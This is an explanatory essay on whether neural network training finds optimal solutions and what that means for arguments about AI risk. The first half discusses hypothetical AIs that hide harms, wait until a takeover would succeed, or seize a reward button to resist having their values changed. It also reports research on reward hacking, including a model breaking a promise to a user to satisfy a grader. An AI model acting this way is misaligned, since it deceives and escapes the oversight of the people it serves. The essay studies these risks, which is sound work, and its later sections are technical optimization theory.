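Predictions that affect what they predict are a bigger problem. Suppose everyone trusts a predictor so much that a bank's chance of failing tomorrow equals whatever the predictor says it is. A prediction of 50% has an expected loss of 0.69. A prediction of 0% has zero loss because the bank survives, and so does a prediction of 100%, because depositors panic and the bank fails. Both of these zero-loss predictions are optimal, but one ruins the bank, so the objective fails Hubinger's test.

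This doesn't mean that training on old text would produce a predictor that ruins banks. The outcomes in old text are already fixed, so forecasts made during training can't change them, and predicting the failure of a bank that survived only increases the loss. The test, however, covers deployment, where forecasts can change the world.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume that a pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and doesn't use one prediction to make later ones easier. It would have no reason to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts. Myopia doesn't rule out the bank run, because there the forecast affects its own outcome. Even a harmless predictor can accurately predict harmful text. If the text so far looks like the work of a hostile AI, the best prediction is what that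 AI would write next. Much of the paper is therefore about how to make a model predict trustworthy people instead.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger argues that purely predictive training should, "even in the limit", produce a predictor and not an agent with goals. Because this has stayed true as models have grown much larger, Hubinger now puts the chance of a catastrophic problem from this stage of training alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. The lower estimate therefore rests on evidence from real, imperfectly trained models, even though the claim is about the limit.

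### When a definition turns into a forecast

In Hubinger's scheme, outer alignment is one of a set of conditions that together are enough to make a system safe, so a system trained on a flawed objective could still be safe. For example, the reward for each crossing of the threshold is not outer aligned, but an agent that always walks straight through the door may never discover that it can earn more by crossing back and forth. To predict whether it will, we need to know what it tries during training, which the definition doesn't cover.

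The definition can also mislead people about what to work on. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023) summarizes an essay by Alex Turner about a common plan to capture what we want almost perfectly in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. This criticism can be right even if nobody believes training reaches the optimum, because developers could work for years on making an objective safe against perfect optimization that no training run will apply.

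Hubinger now explains both terms without mentioning an optimum. In the 2025 essay, he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

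## What do critics say these arguments get wrong about training?

Critics make two different complaints about training. The pseudonymous writer titotal argues that training is too short-sighted a search to find a strategy like taking over the world. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the trained system is not trying to get reward. Either complaint could be right even if the other is wrong, and each would weaken a different part of the case for AI risk.

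### The valley around a takeover

titotal's target is the AI that pursues one fixed goal at any cost, like the paperclip maker in many introductions to AI risk. Nobody knows how to build such a system directly. Developers work by trial and error and keep what scores well, so titotal asks whether trial and error would produce one.

In titotal's example, a factory AI earns reward for making red paint and keeps trying small changes. One day it cuts off a security guard's arm and counts the blood as paint. Its score rises briefly, and then its owners shut it down and delete it. A version that hurt people rarely, and made each case look like an accident, might keep its gains. The argument goes roughly as follows:

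1. Training tries variations and keeps those that score well, so it tends to end on a nearby peak. It can make some long jumps, but searching far away costs time and money.
2. Small, hidden harms can raise the score, so some nearby peaks involve misbehavior.
3. People notice larger harms and shut the system down. Killing a hundred people, or a million, therefore earns less than killing nobody.
4. Defeating all of humanity would earn an enormous reward, because nobody would be left to object.
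5. Every partial version of that strategy runs into step 3, so no series of small improvements leads to it.
6. The systems that survive will have learned habits suited to a world where rebellion fails, such as letting people switch them off. They will probably keep those habits even when rebellion could succeed.

titotal calls the region in step 3 "deletion valley". The argument assumes that AI improves slowly enough to spend a long time able to kill some people but not everyone, and that taking over the world is hard. It also assumes that people punish harm, and titotal admits that they might not. An army could reward an AI for killing a hundred rebels, then a thousand, then a million enemy civilians. That AI would have no valley to cross.

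Local search can miss the global optimum. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honest paint-making earns a reward of 100, a failed takeover earns 0, a successful one earns 1,000,000, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attempt then earns 1,000 on average, ten times as much as honest work, so attempting a takeover is the policy with the highest expected reward. Trial and error would probably never discover this policy, because there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts would all fail, and each failure would push the system back toward honest work.

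titotal also expects selection to remove single-minded systems early. Suppose a red-paint AI learns that its next version will make blue paint. If it cares only about red paint, even a tiny chance of escape is better than none, so it rebels and its owners catch it. An AI with looser goals accepts the upgrade. The single-minded system is also a worse product. When a shop asks for an appealing color for its storefront, it spends a year finding the perfect shade, although a few days' work would have produced one nearly as good.

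### Going around the valley

An AI that can think ahead doesn't have to carry out the half-measures. It could behave well until it judged that a takeover would succeed, so its owners would have no failed attempt to punish. Similarly, a chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate passes through positions that look terrible, but has already worked out the ending. Local search over weights can produce this kind of planner, and Cotra's Alex would need to be such a planner to wait for its chance.

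The argument therefore depends heavily on step 6, that a system able to see this option would not want it. titotal's reason is that "don't kill more than a certain number of people" is a simpler rule than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion. But "don't do things that get you shut down" is also simple, fits the same experience, and permits a successful takeover without an explicit exception. Step 2 even supports this second rule, because a system that has been rewarded for disguised accidents has already learned that harm is rewarded when nobody notices. We can't infer which rule a network will learn from the shape of the reward landscape.

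Deletion also shapes later systems less than the comparison with evolution suggests. Shutting down a deployed network doesn't change its weights, so the incident affects later systems only if developers train on it or abandon the design. Training on it could teach a system to avoid harm or just to avoid getting caught. The red-paint AI rebels early only because it expects no better chance. An AI that expected a better chance later would cooperate, so there would be no misbehavior to select against.

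*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* offers some evidence about how far trained systems go beyond what they have tried. It describes a model that learned many ways to cheat on its training tasks. The model sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments, but its bad behavior hardly spread beyond seeking success or reward where that was fairly easy. A new cheat departs far less from what the model had tried than a takeover would, so this only mildly supports titotal's view.

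The valley is a good reason to doubt that training would find a takeover by rewarding larger and larger harms. But few of the classic arguments claim that it would, because in most of them the AI works out the takeover itself.

### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's complaint would stand even if training could find the best possible policy. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is about what reward does inside the training algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the agent acts, receives a reward, and training then applies this update:

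change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

A robot that sees a piece of trash might pick it up 20% of the time. In a simplified case, a single weight, w, controls this probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the robot picks up the trash and the step size is 0.5, a reward of 1 adds 0.4 to w, which raises the probability to 27%. A reward of 3 raises it to 45%, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 20%. Widely used methods such as PPO replace the reward with the "advantage", which is roughly how much better the action turned out than expected, but it plays the same role in the update.

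The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If that computation was "there's some trash, grab it", the robot becomes more likely to grab trash when it sees some. Nothing in this calculation makes the robot want reward, and the robot may not even receive the reward as an input.

Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a person rewards a trash-collecting robot by pressing a button. A reward optimizer would ignore the trash and press the button itself. Turner expects a robot that cares about trash to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead the robot to collect less trash.

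Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values. It would then seek power without seeking reward, much as Omohundro's chess robot resists reprogramming.

Turner's claim does not depend on whether training reaches the optimum, so evidence that SGD gets stuck does not support it, and evidence that SGD reaches the maximum reward would not refute it. If the robot picks up every piece of trash it can reach, no policy for collecting trash earns more reward, yet the robot may care only about trash. Turner expects reinforcement learning to find "very high reward policies" but denies that they will aim at reward. A system could also want only reward and be bad at getting it, perhaps because training left it at a poor local optimum.

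### Turner's criticism of Bostrom

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner, whose PhD was on the theory of reinforcement learning, applies this point to Bostrom's prediction of wireheading. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Turner replies that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls the strength of the updates. In 2024, Turner added that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally sought to maximize its reward.

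Turner also thinks Bostrom's pessimism has held up poorly, because reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the best tools for making language models behave well. Turner guesses that the mistake began with a figure of speech. Control theorists in the 1950s reasonably talked about minimizing cost. Reinforcement learning researchers later talked about agents maximizing reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase as a description of what the agents want.

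Some of this is unfair to Bostrom, who had other methods in mind. One example in *Superintelligence* is a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of how good each position is. Such a program can choose the move with the highest estimate, so a prediction of future reward does guide its choices. But the estimates only cover positions on a backgammon board, not breaking into the computer that records the wins. Turner is right that wireheading doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but "nonsense" is too strong a word for the rest of the passage.

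Richard Ngo proposed clearing up much of the disagreement by asking separately what the training algorithm optimizes and what the trained policy optimizes. In the trash example, the algorithm optimizes reward, because its updates, averaged over many attempts, move the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. The policy's target may be trash, much as evolution selects for genetic fitness but people mostly pursue other things. Turner's title is then reasonable as a claim about policies but false as a claim about algorithms.

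Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk replied that their 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had already made the distinction. Turner answered that researchers who accept it when asked still forget it when they reason about risk. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner cited a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reinforcement learning as a way of producing reward maximizers. Another commenter suspected that the two were talking about different targets.

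Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, connected the mistake to argmax reasoning. Many classic arguments discuss why the maximum of an objective function is dangerous, which makes it easy to picture a trained policy as the one that maximizes its reward. Järviniemi later added that some forms of reward-seeking are still very likely. On this reading, Turner showed only that reward-seeking is not guaranteed by definition.

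### Could training produce reward seekers anyway?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it often would. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Wherever raters make mistakes, as with Cotra's bug reports, an agent that aims for a high rating has an advantage over one that aims to do good work, so gradient descent should favor the rating-seeking agent over time.

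The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent might come to care about the task. By the time it meets cases where they differ, it might understand its situation well enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano's argument requires training to keep moving the agent toward reward after it has learned other goals, though it doesn't require training to find a global optimum.

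Wei Dai suggested another path, in which the network receives its reward as an input. A curious agent might notice the number, consider trying to increase it, and decide not to. A small change to the weights would reverse that decision and raise the reward, so training should make the change. Pope objected that gradient descent can't look ahead in this way, because if the agent never tries to increase the number, there is no resulting reward to learn from. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, agreed, except that an untried action can still become more likely "as a side effect of generalisation". This exception also weakens titotal's argument.

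The writer Gwern objects that Turner's claim covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning a separate model of the effects of actions. But Gwern argues that even these methods can produce a policy that pursues reward.

In Gwern's example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever. If someone then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one. A network with memory learns to switch levers if it can see its past rewards and the rewarded lever sometimes changes during training. Even with frozen weights, it switches after perhaps five unrewarded pulls. The same update rule trained both networks, which disproves the idea that policy gradients can only build fixed habits.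 The example doesn't show that the network would choose reward over its task, because its task is to pull the rewarded lever.

Reward-seeking is more plausible in language models than in Turner's robot, because language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that his essay had not analyzed this case, and he conceded in a later essay on reward hacking that this earlier exposure gives training something to reinforce.

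Broad training may add to the effect, because thinking about what earns reward can be reinforced on every kind of task, while a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only there. *Reward is not the optimization target* mentions this possibility. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026), reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Turner was optimistic in 2024 but agreed, when asked, that very long reinforcement learning aimed at producing general agents "could be a very bad idea".

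Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested whether models seek reward by changing what the models believed about their graders. Observing cheating alone would not have answered this question, because a model can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without ever thinking about reward. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would show how far the model sided with the grader.

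Højmark and colleagues applied this test at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. Late in the run, what the model believed graders rewarded also strongly affected whether it would break a promise to finish a coding task. In a separate example, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but some stray text indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones.

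That answer nearly meets Turner's definition, because the model gave up the task to satisfy a grader. It is only one answer, but together with the growing gap it suggests that Turner's 2024 statement about the lack of examples is out of date. The test can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Bostrom's wireheading argument requires the first motive, while Cotra's scenario can work with either.

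## Does local search keep training loss from reaching zero?

titotal's argument about the valley needs local search to miss the best-scoring option. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, anyone can check how badly the search misses, because the training loss cannot fall below zero. If training ends at a loss of 0.001, no other setting of the weights could improve on it by more than 0.001.

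Large networks often reach a training loss close to zero. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the training data with random ones, and training still reached zero loss even though there was no longer any pattern to learn. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) set out to explain this result in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*.

For networks like these, premise 3 of the critics' charge is false if the "highest-scoring option" means the lowest training loss. We can't yet infer from this how the trained network behaves on new inputs.

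### Why wide networks can fit their data

Each training example gives a network one equation to satisfy per output. A network with more weights than equations can usually satisfy all of them in many ways, which partly explains why local search can bring training loss to zero. Wide ResNets, a family of image classifiers, have about 100 times as many weights as training examples.

But a solution can exist without gradient descent ever finding it. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent does find one in a simple kind of network. The network has one layer of *m* hidden units, called ReLUs, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each with a fixed plus or minus sign, and divides by √m. Training changes only the weights inside the units.

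The landscape of this network's loss is complicated, so the proof mostly ignores it and follows the errors instead. An error here is the correct answer for a training example minus the network's current answer. A training step that corrects one answer also shifts the others, because all the answers depend on the same weights. The proof collects these effects in a table called the Gram matrix, H. The entry for examples *i* and *j* is the similarity of the two inputs (their dot product) times the share of hidden units that are active on both. After each step,

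new errors = old errors − step size × H × old errors

Take two training inputs of length 1, at an angle of 60° to each other. Their dot product is 0.5, and with random starting weights about a third of the units are active on both, so the entry linking them is about 0.17. Each input has a dot product of 1 with itself and activates half the units, so the other two entries are 0.5. If the errors start at 0.9 and 0.3 and the step size is 1, the first error becomes 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3), or about 0.4. Continuing in the same way gives:

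| Step | First error | Second error | Loss (half the sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.111 | −0.067 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.00003 |

The second error overshoots and changes sign, so the individual errors don't shrink steadily, but their sum and difference do. The sum falls to a third of its previous value at every step (1.2, 0.4, 0.13), and the difference falls to two thirds (0.6, 0.4, 0.27). These factors come from the eigenvalues of H, the numbers by which H multiplies the sum and the difference, here 2/3 and 1/3. The smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate. As long as it stays above zero and the step size is not too large, every combination of errors shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the loss approaches zero.

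The smallest eigenvalue can be zero if two inputs are the same. All four entries of H are then 0.5, and the difference between the errors never changes, because a network can't give two answers to one input. If the labels disagree, its best answer is their average, as with the identical MRI scans in Wentworth's example. Du and colleagues therefore assume that no two inputs are parallel, and prove that the smallest eigenvalue is positive under random starting weights if the network is wide enough.

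H's smallest eigenvalue could still fall during training, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that it doesn't fall too far. H depends on the weights only through which units are active on which examples. If no unit's weights move far, few units switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above half its ideal starting value. In the example, even if it fell to 1/6, each step would still remove at least a sixth of the remaining error. The weights don't need to move far, because the division by √m makes each unit's gradient smaller in a wider network, and the errors shrink so fast that the steps soon become tiny. With enough units, training is over before any unit's weights have moved far enough to push the smallest eigenvalue below half its ideal starting value.

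### How wide is wide enough?

This proof requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10^18 hidden units, and other factors make it larger still. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to networks with many layers and reduced the sixth power to the fourth by using smoother units. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, each layer would then need around 10^24 units. Another proof from the same period required a width that grows with the thirtieth power.

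Some results for shallow networks require far fewer weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) lists one that holds as long as the number of weights exceeds the square of the number of examples. For ImageNet that would be a trillion weights, which is still far more than image classifiers use.

These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang's much narrower networks still fit random labels. The more serious limitation is that the proof relies on the weights staying close to their initial values. A network trained this way behaves like a kernel method, which makes a prediction for a new input by comparing it with the training examples, using a measure of similarity fixed before training. Practical networks change that measure as they train. For example, they learn that ears and whiskers matter for recognizing cats. This ability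 is a large part of why people use them. So the theorem proves that local search can reach the global minimum of a very non-convex loss, but it probably doesn't explain why practical networks reach it.

Newer work tries to drop the assumption that the weights hardly move. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) studies a broad family of networks that includes transformers, the design behind today's language models. Wang proves that gradient descent with step sizes of ordinary magnitude gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, from almost every random start. Wang also proves that every stationary point is a global minimum, except those in a set of weight settings with zero volume.

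Together these results nearly show that transformers can't get stuck. But training ends near a stationary point, not exactly at one, and it could end near an exceptional one, where the slope is tiny but the loss isn't. The result for transformers also requires a minimum width. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025), which presents an earlier version of this framework, gives the number of examples times the dimension of the input as a sufficient width for one of the last layers. With 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, that is 100,000 units, compared with 10^12 if the width had to be the fourth power of the number of examples. This is a big improvement, but the width would still be impractically large for a million photographs.

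### When gradient descent cannot get to zero

Other theorems point the other way, and at first they seem to support the critics.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L² Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, consider networks with fewer weights than output values to match. With 10,000 images and 10 outputs per image, the network has to match 100,000 values. If it has only 50,000 weights and the data are random and unstructured, it is too small for any setting of its weights to fit the data exactly, so neither gradient descent nor a global search can reach zero loss. But real data have structure, and small networks can sometimes fit data exactly if, for instance, the inputs fall into tight clusters.

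Chen and Muñoz Ewald find, as Du's group did, that training a network with enough weights converges to zero loss if the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix stays above some positive number. If that eigenvalue drops to zero, there may be errors that no small change to the weights would reduce, and training can stop before the loss reaches zero.

The risk that local search stops short of zero loss grows with depth. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, construct weights that give certain deep networks exactly zero loss, and show that gradient descent may fail to find such weights. One reason is that the gradient for an early layer is a product of slopes from the layers after it. If ten layers each contribute a slope of 0.1, the product is 10^-10, and training almost stops. Chen and Moore add that the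 finite steps used in practice will almost surely jump over the exact places where the matrix degenerates. But after such a jump, the smooth path studied in the theory may no longer describe training.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) has the result that sounds worst for local search. It proves that SGD and most of its popular variants, including Adam, fail to reach the global minimum in large ReLU networks, with a probability that approaches 1 as the networks grow. The cause is idle units, which are ReLUs that output zero on every training example. Their gradient is zero, so training never changes them. Suppose each unit independently has a 1% chance of starting out idle. In a network with 1,000 units, the chance that none is idle is about 1 in 23,000. Using an idle unit would lower the loss a little, so a network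 that has one is not at the global minimum.

This theorem is about whether SGD misses the exact minimum by any amount, however small. One idle unit in a thousand may raise the loss very little, and Do and colleagues stress that SGD may still succeed by ending slightly above the lowest possible loss. They also assume that the lowest possible loss is greater than zero. If a network can fit its data perfectly without the idle units, using them can't lower the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks that reach zero loss, which are the strongest evidence that local search works.

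Training can also bring the loss ever closer to zero without the weights settling on a solution. Chen and Muñoz Ewald give the example of a toy network with one weight, θ, whose answer is θ/(θ² + 1) when the right answer is 0. The loss is zero at θ = 0. But if θ starts at 2, where the loss is 0.08, the loss falls as θ moves away from zero. By the time θ reaches 10, the loss is about 0.005, and it keeps approaching zero as θ grows without limit. Something similar happens in ordinary classifiers, whose usual loss is zero only if the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. The weights can grow indefinitely while the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and beyond. For predicting the network's behavior, a loss this close to zero is nearly the same as a loss of zero.

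### Language models stop well above zero

The language models that most people now worry about get most of their training in the first stage, called pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity.

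Nobody can always guess what a person will write next. Suppose people who write "I really like" go on to write "chocolate" 40% of the time, "music" 40% and "dogs" 20%. The best possible prediction gives those probabilities, and its average loss is 1.05. The loss can't reach zero for the same reason it can't when two identical inputs have different labels.

A network could go below that floor on its training text by memorizing it. Most long passages occur only once, so a large enough network could identify each one from its opening and reproduce the rest. But memorizing a passage usually takes many repetitions, and developers train a model on most of its text only once or a few times. The first time a model is trained on a passage, its loss measures how well it predicts new text. Large language models also typically train on many more tokens than they have weights, whereas Wide ResNets have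 more weights than training examples.

Pretraining loss therefore ends well above zero, so the simple reply to the critics doesn't work here. But this doesn't show that local search got stuck. In the example, a loss of 1.1 would be nearly perfect prediction, even though it is much further from zero than the training loss image classifiers typically reach. Nobody knows how unpredictable text really is, so we can't tell how far a language model is from the best possible predictor.

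### The fall in loss during 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that developers should therefore track and share how well their models predict. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released unusually detailed figures on the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that had been kept out of training.

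In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen seven times faster, at a rate of about 0.156 a year. In relative terms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and has risen at about 17% a year since.

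The later models predict the same code much better, so the earlier models were not close to the lowest achievable loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are nearly the same, although the models came out almost three years apart. From those figures alone, someone could have concluded that pretraining had reached the limit of what anyone can predict.

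But we can't tell from the figures how much further the loss could fall. A loss of 0.50, for example, could keep falling at the new rate for two and a half years if the floor is 0.10, but for only about four months if the floor is 0.45. The measurements so far are compatible with either floor.

The figures also don't show that SGD used to get stuck in local minima and has stopped doing so. Each point is a separate network, and its loss can be lower than its predecessor's because it has more weights, because it trained on more or better data, or because training found a better setting of the weights. Only the last reason involves local search. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation for the sudden change is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed it and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Raschka would like to see the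 same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate bigger training runs from better methods. He also mentions the amount of code in the training data as one source of gains, and a model trained on more code should do better on a test made of code.

There are doubts about the measurement too. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If a line of code has a total loss of 15, the average loss per token is 0.5 when the model splits the line into 30 tokens and 0.6 when it splits it into 25 longer ones, although it predicts the line equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

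The use of code seems to be less of a problem. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the three measures correlated strongly. Among models with equal pretraining loss, newer ones still scored higher on a combined index of benchmarks, gaining 6.9 points a year. That is about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. A lot of progress therefore comes from later training and other changes that don't bring a model any closer to the lowest pretraining loss. Even if anyone had an estimate of the distance to that optimum, it would leave out much of what determines how capable the finished system is.

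### Fine-tuning on small datasets

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations that show how an assistant should answer. A thousand conversations of 200 tokens each contain 200,000 tokens, so a model with 8 billion weights has 40,000 weights per token. Developers can also train on the whole set as many times as they like.

Under these conditions the loss can fall close to zero, even though the text is just as unpredictable as before. If one conversation about desserts contains "I really like chocolate" and another about concerts contains "I really like music", the model can learn to use the earlier words to give each continuation a probability near 1. This would fail only if everything before the last word were identical, in which case the lowest possible average loss on that word would be 0.69, the same as for predicting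 a fair coin toss.

Developers often stop training before the loss gets that low, because repeating the data past a certain point tends to make predictions on new text worse. The remaining loss is then a result of their decision to stop. The maze agent that copies a human player is similar, because a large network that goes through the 10,000 recordings enough times will probably reproduce every move.

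## Which of the many zero-loss solutions does training find?

Many settings of a network's weights can reproduce every move in the 10,000 recorded mazes, but they can produce different moves in a new maze. All of them have zero loss, so the loss can't explain why training ends at one and not another. That depends on where the weights start and how the training method changes them. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to find some zero-loss solutions and not others.

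### One example and two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, so the zero-loss solutions form an infinite line.

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so every step changes the second weight by twice as much as the first. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2). From (3, 0), they approach (3.4, 0.8). The weights (1005, −500) fit equally well, but neither run can reach them, because no multiple of (1, 2) leads there from either start. Training would have to start from a point such as (1000, −510).

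| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 |
| (1000, −510) | (1005, −500) | 5 | 1005 |

Local search still reaches zero training loss here, but it determines every prediction that the training example leaves open. Training never changes the prediction on the input (2, −1), because that input is at right angles to the training input. The prediction stays at 0 in the first run and 6 in the second.

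The same thing happens in linear models of any size. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient descent and SGD on the squared error both converge to the zero-loss solution closest to the starting point. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm of (1, 2) is about 2.2, and that of (1005, −500) is about 1,120. Vardi and Shamir (2020) give a short proof in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the closest zero-loss solution is the only one that such steps can reach.

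The way a network stores its weights also affects which solution training finds. Vardi and Shamir describe earlier work on networks that make the same linear predictions but build each weight from products of trained numbers. If those numbers start very small, training approaches the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. In our example, that solution is (0, 2.5), which predicts 0 on the input (1, 0).

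### Wide margins

In ordinary classifiers, the weights can keep growing while the loss approaches zero. In a linear classifier, this growth doesn't affect the predicted labels, which depend only on the direction of the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that whenever a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin one, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no term for this distance, but the distance affects training because an example with a score of *s* for the correct label contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−s). If two equally long inputs have scores of 5 and 10, the first affects the step about 150 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10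 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence it.

Training converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The loss shrinks roughly like 1/t after *t* steps, but the distance from that direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, while the distance falls by about half. Bao (2026) shows in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the direction becomes roughly right much sooner, although the guarantee allows a fairly large error. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that the maximum-margin result also depends on the loss, and fails for losses that fall off too slowly as the score rises.

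Deeper networks are harder to analyze. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks where multiplying all the weights by a number *c* multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers in a simple ReLU network. Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network, for example, multiplies its output by 8. They proved that once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, never decreases. When they trained networks to classify handwritten digits, the margin was still growing long after the networks had fitted the data.

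The direction of the weights then tends toward a KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Vardi warns that such a point may not have the largest margin even among nearby points. Local search can therefore push the training loss toward zero, its global minimum, without reaching the largest possible margin.

These results don't cover networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, or most networks with constant terms. Transformers have skip connections, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to language models. Pretraining also ends well above zero loss, so results about training near zero loss are more relevant to fine-tuning.

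### Large steps and flat minima

In the two-weight model, the step size doesn't affect where training ends, as long as it is small enough for training to converge. It can affect the endpoint in networks with more than one layer.

Consider a network with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, that outputs a × b when the input is 1. If the target is also 1, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. These minima are not equally flat. At each of them, the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 25 at (5, 0.2). Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the error by about

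1 − step size × curvature

If the step size times the curvature is more than 2, each step multiplies the error by a number below −1, so the error changes sign and grows. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose curvature is above 20.

Suppose training starts at (5, 0.3). With a step size of 0.01, the weights settle very near (5, 0.2). With a step size of 0.1, they overshoot further and further, and the loss climbs from 0.125 to about 8.5 in seven steps. The swings also shrink the larger weight, which moves the network to a flatter part of the landscape. There the loss falls again, and the weights settle at about (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is about 13.

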